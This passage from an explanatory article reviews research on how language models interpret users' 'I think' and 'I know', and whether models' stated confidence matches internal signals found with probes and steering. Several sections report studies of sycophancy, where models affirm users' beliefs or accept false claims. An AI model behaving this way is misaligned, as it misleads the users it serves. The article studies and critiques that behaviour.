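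To find out whether this attention caused the errors, the researchers lowered the scores of the claim's tokens while the model wrote its answer. Subtracting 2 from a score multiplies exp(*s*) by about 0.14, so the claim has much less direct influence on the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. As a control, they asked the model whether the same false claims were true, where the right answer was no. Its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so it hadn't just started saying yes to everything. None of the other nine models improved by more than about a point, and one got worse, so attention to the claim explains some of the errors in only one of the ten models.

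On balance, confusion between the two tasks is a good explanation for how most of the models behave, mainly because the results reverse with "seriously doubt" and newer models easily handle Mary's beliefs. This is encouraging for developers, because adding an instruction is easier than teaching a model a new ability. But it doesn't help a user who mentions a false belief in passing and hasn't written the instruction. Permanently banning fact-checking would also be a poor remedy, since it could suppress corrections that users need.

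### Whether models know what the words mean

A model might know what "believe" means and still misuse weaker or subtler expressions. Li and colleagues tested this with short stories like those psychologists use with children. For example, someone has hidden a toy in a red, green or blue box, and the model chooses between saying the toy "has to" be in the blue box and saying it "may" be there. "Has to" is the better choice if the story rules out red and green, and "may" is better if it rules out only red.

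The test covered eight open-weight models from 2024. The four with 7 or 8 billion parameters chose correctly between 51% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The four with 70 or 72 billion scored between 80% and 95%. All of them did better with "has to" than with "may".

Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. Qwen2-7B did so 2.4% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have chosen the same expression in both versions nearly every time. Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the large models, got both right 91% of the time.

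In a second experiment, on verbs such as "know", "believe" and "doubt", models were better at reporting facts than at reporting beliefs held with varying certainty. Small models may therefore misread a user's "I think" partly because they understand such words poorly. This explanation is less likely to apply to large models.

### How much a marker should change the answer

Recognising a belief doesn't settle what to do with it. How much a user's claim should count depends on how sure the model already is and on how informative the user's wording is. Probability theory makes this precise:

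new odds = old odds × (how often users say this when it is true ÷ how often they say it when it is false).

A user's "I think" or "I know" ought to matter a great deal when the model is unsure, and hardly at all on well-known facts. Suppose a model gives its own answer a 90% chance of being right, or odds of 9 to 1, and a user names a different answer, X. In this invented example, users write "I think it's X" three times as often when X is right as when it is wrong, and "I know it's X" twelve times as often. After "I think", the odds in favour of the model's answer fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, and the model should keep it. After "I know", they fall to 9 to 12, or 43%, and it should switch. If the model had started at 99.9%, it would still be about 99% sure after "I know".

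No experiment has used "I think" and "I know" to compare models with this standard. Several have tested whether stronger wording from a user has more effect, but their results conflict.

### Early evidence that "certain" lowers accuracy

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, added 50 different markers to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's…", and had the model fill in the answer. GPT-3's accuracy was 47% with hedged openings and 40% with confident openings, although the researchers had expected any effect to favor the confident ones. On one set of questions, GPT-3 scored 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and 42% after "I'm certain it's".

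Factive verbs caused most of the loss in accuracy. The opening "We realize it's" reduced accuracy on capital cities to 14%, while many other openings gave perfect scores on the same questions. When the opening gave a percentage, accuracy was usually highest for percentages between 70% and 90%, then fell at 100%. Nguyen and Salim later found a drop at 100% on a quite different task.

To explain this, Zhou and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of text for pretraining. In its section from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, people who asked questions used confident phrases more than people who answered them:

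| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the solution write "I think this should work for you". A model that has learned from such text could associate "I'm sure" with people who don't know the answer. The phrase "100%" was also a poor sign of certainty. In a sample of 100 uses, only 3 expressed complete certainty and 44 were negated, often in phrases like "I'm not 100% sure".

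This is a plausible explanation, but the researchers did not test it by retraining a model on different text. The effect also shrank as models improved, and for GPT-4 the difference between hedged and confident openings was about three points. The prompts contained no claim for the model to weigh, because the marker began the model's own answer and the model had to fill in the rest. The results therefore show that models had picked up human habits of wording, but not how they treat a user's opinion.

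### Why "I believe" can attract more agreement

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested users' own claims more directly in *Ask Don't Tell*, a study for the UK AI Security Institute. They measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's view rather than engage with it critically. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable subjects, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into a plain statement, a belief ("I believe that…") and a conviction ("I am convinced that…"), along with negative versions and versions about what "the user" believes. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each replied to all 440 prompts ten times.

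Two AI graders scored every reply from 0 to 15 for features such as flattery, excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement. AI judges have biases, such as marking down hedged answers. One grader also gave consistently higher scores than the other, and the analysis accounted for that difference.

Questions produced almost no sycophancy. Among the other prompts, it was lowest for plain statements (coefficient −0.14), higher for beliefs (0.72) and highest for convictions (0.82). Going from a plain statement to a belief multiplies the odds of a reply scoring above any given level of sycophancy by about 2.4 (*e*⁰·⁸⁶, where 0.86 is the difference between the two coefficients). Going from a belief to a conviction multiplies them by 1.1 (*e*⁰·¹⁰).

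Most of the increase in sycophancy came with the words "I believe", and expressing a stronger belief added little. Dubois and colleagues describe sycophancy as rising with the certainty that the user expresses, but that description fits only if a plain statement counts as the least certain of the three phrasings. People hear "I believe" as less certain than a plain statement. If models interpreted it the same way, "I believe" would have attracted the least agreement, but it attracted more than the plain statement did.

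The subject matter may explain this. On a matter of taste, "I believe" expresses little doubt but makes the opinion personal. A model that disagrees with "Al dente pasta is better" is only commenting on pasta, but if the user wrote "I believe al dente pasta is better", it is contradicting the user. Consistent with this, "I believe" and "I am convinced" drew modestly more sycophancy than "the user believes" and "the user is convinced" (0.88 against 0.66).

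The experiment did not include "I know", and none of its questions had a clearly correct answer. A model that agrees with a user's opinion about pasta to please them might still disagree when the user gets a date wrong.

### Turning statements into questions

Because questions drew so little sycophancy, the researchers tried converting users' statements into questions. In the one-step version, they told the model to first restate the message as a question, without the "I", and then answer it. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" becomes "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In the two-step version, one model rewrote the message and another answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.

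| Treatment of the user's statement | Coefficient | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, relative to no treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.13 | 1 |
| Instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Two-step rewriting | −0.55 | 0.19 |

Both kinds of rewriting worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" helped much less. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* summary page recommends that developers add the rewriting instruction and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X.

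However, rewriting a claim as a question discards information. "I think p", "I know p" and "p" all become the same question, so a model that answers only the question can't give the claims different weights. It also loses the information that the user believes p, which KaBLE tests for. Ignoring the user's wording prevents the model from giving it the wrong weight, which is reasonable for a question about pasta but less so when the user has seen something the model hasn't.

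### Hedged claims about facts

On matters of fact, hedging can reduce a claim's influence, as it should. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, took 3,462 facts, replaced each with a falsehood such as "The capital of France is London", and expressed the falsehood in 19 ways. After each one they asked the model whether the false answer was right and whether the true answer was right. They counted only facts that the model had got right beforehand, and calculated

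context-following rate = answers that follow the claim ÷ (answers that follow the claim + answers that keep to the fact).

If a model follows the claim for 30 facts, keeps to the truth for 60 and contradicts itself on 10, its rate is 30 ÷ 90, or 33%.

Across 16 open-weight models with up to 30 billion weights, weak wording such as "might be" and reports of other people's beliefs, such as "My brother believes…", persuaded models significantly less than average. Appeals to authority and commands such as "Remember that…" persuaded them more. Strong wording such as "definitely" had no reliable effect. In two of the three model families, larger models were harder to persuade.

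This doesn't contradict the pasta result, since Du and colleagues measured whether models accepted a falsehood, while Dubois and colleagues measured how agreeable models were. But a brother's belief is not the user's, so neither experiment shows what happens when a user writes "I believe the capital is London".

*Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, 2025) came closer. Its simulated user suggested an answer with "I think the answer is…" and sometimes added "I am about 20% sure I am correct" or the same sentence with 80%. One task was to predict how an unfinished conversation would end, for example whether a negotiation would lead to a deal. The table shows how far each model's accuracy fell when the suggestion was wrong.

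| Model | No confidence stated | "80% sure" | "20% sure" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 72B | 21.0 points | 20.2 points | 17.4 points |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 38.5 points | 36.3 points | 35.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 39.2 points | 42.2 points | 42.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 points | 49.1 points | 47.5 points |

The two larger models discounted the less confident suggestion by only one to three points. On factual and reasoning questions, "20% sure" also misled all three tested models two to three points less than "80% sure" did.

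That discount is much too small. If a prediction has only two possible outcomes, a user who is 20% sure of one is 80% sure of the other. A model that interpreted the 20% literally would have moved towards the other answer, which was the right one in this experiment. Instead, Qwen2's accuracy fell by 17 points. Sicilia and colleagues also had people rate some of its explanations, and only 1.5% of those mentioned relying on the user's suggestion.

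*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises the possibility that any claim in a prompt can sway a model, whoever made it, and proposes testing this by attributing the same wrong answer to different sources. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) uses a similar comparison, presenting a wrong option as a neutral suggestion, after "I think", or as the view of a senior doctor or economist. If the neutral version swayed a model as much as "I think" did, the model would be responding to the presence of an answer, regardless of who offered it.

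### One false claim, introduced three ways

Suppose the user who has the wrong capital for Mauritania is planning a trip to an embassy there. The model is almost certain that the capital is Nouakchott, so it should give the same plain correction however the user opens the message. The opening, such as "I think" or "I know", should affect what the model infers about the user's belief and what else it includes in the reply.

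| The user writes | What the user has conveyed | What the reply should add to the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I think the capital is Nouadhibou" | A belief, with some doubt | Very little, since the user has left room for a correction |
| "The capital is Nouadhibou" | A belief, presented as fact | A suggestion to check any bookings, since the user may have acted on it |
| "I know the capital is Nouadhibou" | A firm belief, which the user takes to be knowledge | An acknowledgement that the user was sure, and a source they can check |

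If the user later asks "What did I believe the capital was?", the answer is Nouadhibou in all three cases. If the user asks "Did I know what the capital was?", the answer is no in all three, including the one where the user said "I know". The model shouldn't begin its reply to "I know" with "Yes, and…", because that would also accept the false claim.

Whether a user says "I think" or "I know" should matter more when the model has less other evidence. Suppose a user is describing the street they live on, and an old listing gives five as the bakery's closing time. "I know it shuts at six" is probably better evidence than the listing, but if the user only says "I think it shuts at six", the model still has a reason to check the listing.

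## Whether models have an internal measure of confidence

When a chat model writes "I think it's Nouakchott", the hedge can be accurate only if something inside the model distinguishes its less reliable answers from its more reliable ones. Token probabilities and sampling consistency suggest that something does, but both measure the model's output. Researchers have also looked for confidence in the computation that produces the output, and have found several signals that could be called confidence but don't all track the same thing.

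### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text in layers, and the numbers it computes for each token at each layer are its activations. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that uses the activations to predict a property, such as whether an answer is right. Steering means adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes. Patching means copying activations from one run of the model into another.

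Probes and steering usually treat a property, such as confidence, as a direction. The activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, so they mark a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Subtracting the average point for low-confidence answers from the average point for high-confidence answers gives a direction from less to more confident. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

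A probe may detect information that the model never uses, so results from steering and patching are stronger evidence. These methods require access to the activations, and all the experiments below that used them were on open-weight models.

A model's activations can contain signs of uncertainty that its output doesn't. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a very small Qwen model answered the same maths question repeatedly. Its answers agreed with one another but were wrong. Measured by the consistency of those answers, its confidence would be high, yet its activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

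### Two hypotheses about stated confidence

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model. Its reply, a number or a label such as "Almost certain", is called its verbal confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated where verbal confidence comes from. The model might work out its confidence only on request, by looking back over the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer automatically while producing it, store the result and retrieve it when asked.

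Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers. It first answered trivia questions, and got about 77% right. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, then gave it a prompt with four parts:

1. the question and the model's own answer
2. a line break
3. an instruction to rate the answer, without any reasoning, in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain"
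4. a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the later instruction to rate the answer. If they contain a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model must have computed it before the request. But the model might have anticipated an assessment, because the prompt opens by introducing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier.

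### Tracing the signal from the answer to the rating

In the steering experiment, the researchers calculated a direction from low-confidence to high-confidence trials, then added or subtracted it at one position and layer at a time. At the line break, adding it raised the rating and subtracting it lowered it, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25. Steering also worked at the final colon, in later layers (30 to 35). Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. The answers contained no hedges, so the direction can't just reflect cautious wording.

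For patching, the researchers hid the answer from the model by replacing the input for each answer token with an average from 100 other trials. The model's ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer brought back some of the lost confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring them at the final colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. The result at the colon proves little, because the model computes its output directly from the activations there.

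Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the line break holds only a copy of the answer, from which the model works out a rating later. They took the line break's activations from a question with a low rating and put them into a question with a high one. The high rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised a low rating. Both shifts were much larger than the general disruption caused by control swaps between questions with similar ratings.

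The last experiment blocked the model's attention between particular tokens, so that one token could no longer use information from another. The prompt was shorter, and the model had to give a rating from 0 to 9.

| Link that the researchers cut | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the final colon to the question and answer | About 10%, the same as for a control token | None |
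| From the final colon to the line break | Up to 21% | 30–36 |
| From the line break to the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |

The order of the layers suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon. The first row is evidence against the idea that the model goes back to the question and answer when it gives a rating.

Kumaran and colleagues call this route dominant, though not the only one. The blocking experiment is stronger evidence that the route exists than that it is dominant, since about four in five ratings stayed the same when the link was cut. With the original, longer prompt, cutting the link from the final colon to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or so tokens between them passed the information along.

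The main pattern held for maths and exam questions, for ratings from 0 to 100, and for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It mostly held for Magistral Small, which reasons in writing before it answers, but erasing the signal at the line break had no effect on that model, apparently because its written reasoning contained copies of the signal. The trivia answers were typically only a few tokens long, so it is unclear where a model would store how confident it is in one sentence of a long essay.

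### More than token probabilities, but no more accurate

The stored signal seems to be more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Activations at the last token before the answer directly produce the probabilities for the answer's first word, but steering them had no effect on the rating. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer separately after producing it.

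Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. It does contain something extra, but that didn't make the ratings more accurate. The ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, also found that token probabilities were the best calibrated measure of confidence and stated numbers the worst, at least on multiple-choice questions. Consistency among repeated answers ranked second and hedge words third.

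### Confidence and the decision to abstain

An internal measure of confidence matters more if the model acts on it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether confidence influences a model's choice between answering and abstaining.

GPT-4o correctly answered 63.7% of 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers then added a fifth option, to abstain, and told the model it was better to be safe than sorry. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on. At a calibrated confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. An extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

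Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or its subject matter, but it was still far from a full explanation. The statistical fit based on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, on a scale where 1 would be perfect.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B along a "confidence" direction. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they steered it hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they steered it hardest towards high confidence. The way they built the direction accounts for some of this large difference. They contrasted questions on which an answer beat the abstain option by a wide margin with questions on which it won narrowly, so adding the direction was likely to favour answering, whether or not it represents confidence.

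They also estimated that 67% of the steering effect came from probability shifting from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% from a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence. The first figure also partly follows from the setup, because the model picked whichever option had the highest probability.

In a final test, the models had to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated level. They abstained more often as the level rose, which suggests they can apply a rule to their own confidence. But Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

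In all four models studied, verbal confidence helped predict whether the model would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities. But it was worse than token probabilities at predicting whether the answer was right, and added little information about this.

### Standing by an answer and being right

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence in a separate step. The prompt did not mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model saw its answer again and had to commit to it or abstain. A fictitious user would see the answer if the model committed, or "I don't know" if it abstained.

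Each confidence measure could then predict two outcomes, whether the answer was right and whether the model would stand by it. Kumaran compared them with

decision–truth gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

The table covers four models that answered without written reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B), on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Kumaran used separate questions to rescale the token probabilities to fit each model's accuracy. This rescaling doesn't affect their AUROC.

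| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating in ten classes | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Calibrated token probabilities | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |

An AUROC of 0.53 is barely better than guessing. The ratings consistently predicted the model's decision better than they predicted the truth, while token probabilities usually predicted both about equally well.

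A positive gap doesn't prove much by itself. The perfectly calibrated model described earlier gave 90% confidence to half its answers and 30% to the rest, with an AUROC of 0.81. If it abstained on the whole 30% group, its confidence would predict whether it abstained with an AUROC of 1, so the gap would be 0.19.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of the class ratings that token probabilities could account for, and tested what was left. He then did the reverse, removing the part of the token probabilities that overlapped with the ratings.

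| What was left | Median AUROC for the decision | Median AUROC for correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class ratings without the shared part | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probabilities without the shared part | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of the ratings still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but on average it did not predict whether the answer was right. The remaining part of the token probabilities predicted both. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer. He doesn't claim that it carries no information about correctness, since the full ratings predicted correctness better than chance.

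The gap also appeared in four models that reason in writing, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and was positive in 15 of 16 cases across four question sets. But token probabilities lost their advantage over verbal confidence, which was the better guide to correctness in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the probability of the last token is a poor measure of any uncertainty during its reasoning.

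The activations of Gemma 4 31B supported the same conclusion. Kumaran fitted two probes to the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. One predicted the coming decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared along with the answer.

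That signal was nearly binary. The activations formed two clusters along the decision direction, with 15.7% of the answers in the smaller one, and the model went on to abstain on 15.3%. The directions for the decision and for correctness were almost exactly perpendicular. Kumaran then took a direction for verbal confidence, removed the part it shared with the direction for token probabilities, and steered the model with the remainder. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

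### Committing without confidence

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that changing one of verbal confidence and readiness to commit changes the other, but not the reverse. This suggests that verbal confidence is more than readiness to commit. They studied three open-weight models with 32 billion weights that write long chains of reasoning. In about 87% of the chains, the model proposed only one distinct answer, yet on average it proposed an answer about eight times before it stopped. Between proposals it often wrote "Wait" or "But" and started checking again.

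After each proposal, the researchers had the model complete the sentence "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They calculated a confidence direction from the ratings and a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. Steering with the confidence direction changed both the ratings and the chance that the model would start checking again. Steering with the commitment direction was just as effective at changing that chance, but had little effect on the ratings. For Olmo 3 32B, the difference in rating between steering up and steering down was 4.7 points with the confidence direction and 1.1 with the commitment direction. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.03.

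Confidence seems to influence commitment without being the same thing. The models sometimes stopped with a phrase like "Given how much time I have spent", which is commitment without much confidence. There are two reasons to be cautious about using this result against Kumaran's. Ending a chain of reasoning is a different decision from showing an answer to a user. The commitment direction may also capture little more than the next word, since the words most closely associated with it included "But" and "However".

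Steering with the confidence direction also changed the models' wording. In one competition problem, Olmo originally wrote that it thought the answer was 107, which was correct, but then suggested it might be smaller. With added confidence, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and finished. Adding a little confidence from the start shortened the models' reasoning by 8% to 20% on average, but Olmo's score on a hard maths competition fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, evidently because some of the doubts had been useful.

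### What a model's "I know" would report

The work on the line break shows when Gemma computes its confidence, and that token probabilities don't explain most of it. The work on commitment shows what that confidence predicts. Both point to the same position, just after the answer. Plausibly, the model evaluates its answer there, stores the result, and uses it both to rate the answer and to decide whether to stand by it. This is a real self-evaluation, but it is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct.

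It is harder to say whether the verdict is a readiness to commit to an answer or just a poor estimate of whether the answer is correct. If the model overrates an answer and stores that mistake, it will rate the answer higher and be more likely to commit to it, even though the answer is no more likely to be right. Removing the part of the verdict shared with token probabilities would then leave a remainder that predicts the decision but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. He allows for something like this, noting that a subjective estimate doesn't have to be accurate to count as confidence.

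Either way, if a model's "I know" draws on this verdict, the user learns that the model would stand by the answer. This resembles Austin's account, in which "I know" expresses a commitment. But a listener who hears "I know" normally takes the claim to be true, and the verdict is weak evidence that it is. At an AUROC of 0.6, the model would rate a right answer above a wrong one only 60% of the time. Making "I know" mark the right answers would require tying the verdict more closely to correctness, as well as teaching the model when to use the phrase.

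### Sounding unsure and being unsure

A model can also sound unsure for reasons that have little to do with how unsure it is. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a single direction for sounding unsure. They compared questions that drew heavily hedged answers with questions that drew confident ones, using three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Adding the resulting direction made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A direction calculated from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

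To measure how unsure the models were, the researchers sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and calculated how widely the answers were spread across the groups. This measure, called semantic entropy, is closely related to sampling consistency. Its correlation with how unsure the answers sounded averaged about 0.3 across the three models (1 would be a perfect match). For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.59 on one question set and 0.05 on another.

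Ji and colleagues used the mismatch to correct the wording. When a detector flagged an answer as probably false, they added the direction for sounding unsure, in proportion to how far the model's uncertainty exceeded the doubt it expressed. They also tested a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows averages across three question sets.

| Model | Confident false answers, before and after | Refusals to answer, before and after |
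| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident false answers fell by about 30% on average, while correct answers fell by one or two percentage points. Much of the fall in confident false answers came from the models declining to answer rather than hedging. For Llama 3.1 8B, confident false answers fell by 10.1 points and false answers of every kind fell by 6.7 points, about two-thirds as much.

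The researchers also tried steering Llama 3.1 8B with random directions. On two question sets, these had much less effect than the real direction. On the third, TriviaQA, a random direction cut confident false answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, and the real direction cut them only to 19.0%. All the answers were at most a sentence long.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar split between a model's accuracy and its stated confidence. They tested open-weight models of the same size on questions with checkable answers. One probe used activations from before Qwen 2.5 7B began to answer to predict how often it would get a question right over 50 attempts. The probe's predictions had a 0.80 correlation with the model's accuracy. Another probe predicted the confidence the model would state when the prompt asked only for its confidence.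 The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information but fails to report it. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence for this than they look. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. Values along perpendicular directions can also be correlated. The axes on a chart of height against weight are perpendicular, but taller people tend to be heavier. The two probes were also trained on different prompts, which may have made their directions differ more.

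The correction they built is more convincing. For each question, they used the first probe to estimate the model's likely accuracy, then steered its stated confidence to match. On maths problems, this reduced the expected calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The activations must therefore contain a usable estimate of accuracy. But the researchers trained the probe on questions whose outcomes they already knew, so the result doesn't show that the model would use the estimate by itself. In Gemma, Kumaran and colleagues could even predict correctness from positions where steering had no effect on the confidence ratings.

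Chat models usually answer and express confidence in the same reply, and Miao and Ungar found that combining these tasks changed how Qwen's internal directions for confidence and accuracy were related. When Qwen only had to rate its confidence, the two directions were slightly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When a single prompt asked it to rate its confidence and solve the problem, they were largely opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. The researchers suggest that signs of hard work on a problem raise the model's confidence, but they did not test this.

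### Different reasons for doubt

Someone who says "I think" may be unsure because the question is ambiguous, they lack information, or the evidence conflicts, but the phrase doesn't show which. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) looked for a separate direction for each of these three kinds of uncertainty, and a fourth for uncertainty in general.

They began with lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into the four kinds. For each word, they used an existing technique to estimate which direction in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce that word later. For each kind, they subtracted the average direction for the certainty words from the average for the doubt words, then adjusted the four results to be perpendicular to one another. The method needs no training and no record of which answers were right.

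Comparing the activations at each token with the four directions shows how the model's uncertainty changes over the course of an answer. For example, Qwen 3.5 was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia. It answered that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's dominant hand, and that Hamlet did love Ophelia but rejected her cruelly. The activations were closest to the direction for missing information at "specifies" and to the direction for conflicting evidence at "love".

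The researchers scored each whole answer by multiplying the directions' strength at the end of the model's reasoning by the average spread of the model's token probabilities. Across three open-weight reasoning models and four sets of questions, this score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71. Counting the tokens in the answer gave 0.69, because models tend to write more when they are wrong. When the researchers compared only answers of similar length, the AUROC for the token count fell to 0.52, close to chance, while the AUROC for their score was 0.69.

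The directions come from words of doubt, but in these models their strength is also somewhat related to whether an answer is wrong. Strength alone, without the token probabilities, predicted errors among answers of similar length with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68. Steering along the directions also made the models hesitate over easy questions.

The evidence for four separate kinds of uncertainty is weaker. The benchmarks record only whether an answer was right, so the scores can't confirm whether the model was uncertain because the question was ambiguous or because it lacked a fact. Support for the labels comes mainly from examples like the one about Hamlet and from contrasting pairs of prompts. In one contrast, the direction for conflicting evidence brought up words like "controversial". If the labels hold up in a direct test, a model could replace "I think" with a hedge that gives the reason,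 such as "sources disagree" or "it depends which one you mean".

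## Whether a model's hedges match its internal confidence

A model can have a usable internal estimate of its confidence and still write the same unhedged sentence whether that estimate is high or low. To measure how closely wording matches confidence, researchers usually compare an answer's decisiveness (how certain it sounds) with its sampling consistency (how much repeated answers agree with it), both on a scale from 0 to 1.

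### The faithful generation score

Yona and colleagues split an answer into separate claims and calculate

F = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" Suppose a model answers Elmo, and 6 in 10 repeated answers agree, so its confidence is 0.6. The table shows how four replies would score. For each hedge, it uses the middle of the range that the paper assigns to that phrase. Those ranges are based on the averages of human estimates that Vogel and colleagues compiled.

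| Reply | Decisiveness | F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It's Elmo" | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| "It's very likely Elmo" | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| "It's likely Elmo" | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| "It's unlikely to be Elmo" | 0.25 | 0.65 |

F doesn't depend on whether Elmo did it. Hedging too much lowers F as much as hedging too little. Yona and colleagues give the example of a reply that calls Barack Obama an American politician and then adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." If the model's confidence is 1.0 in the first claim and 0.9 in the second, and a reader would rate their decisiveness at 1.0 and 0.5, the gaps are 0 and 0.4, and F is 0.8.

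A high score can also require odd replies. If only 3 in 10 repeated answers name Elmo, the faithful reply is that it's unlikely to be Elmo, even if no other suspect came up more often.

### Who decides how certain a sentence sounds

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give to a claim, judging only by the reply. Asking people to rate thousands of replies is expensive, so researchers use a second language model instead, and the accuracy of the scores depends on how well that model judges the replies.

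Yona and colleagues had Google's Gemini Ultra rate common hedges, and its ratings generally agreed with a survey of human readers. *MetaFaith* later tested the same scoring method on a harder set of 300 short answers that each contained a hedge. The method's ratings correlated at only 0.21 with the average human rating. Liu and colleagues tried other judges and instructions until they reached 0.67, which still leaves more than half of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

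Eikema and colleagues report a much higher figure, 0.92, for GPT-5, but they wrote the labels for that comparison themselves, following published averages for each phrase. The result shows that GPT-5 can apply such averages, but it is weaker evidence of how the replies sound to ordinary readers.

Readers also interpret a hedge as a range of confidence levels rather than a single number. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that each of 80 hedged or confident answers might express. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. The true ranges are probably wider, because the researchers dropped annotators whose ranges were far from the intended level. The gap of 0.02 for "It's likely Elmo" is too small to be meaningful compared with these ranges.

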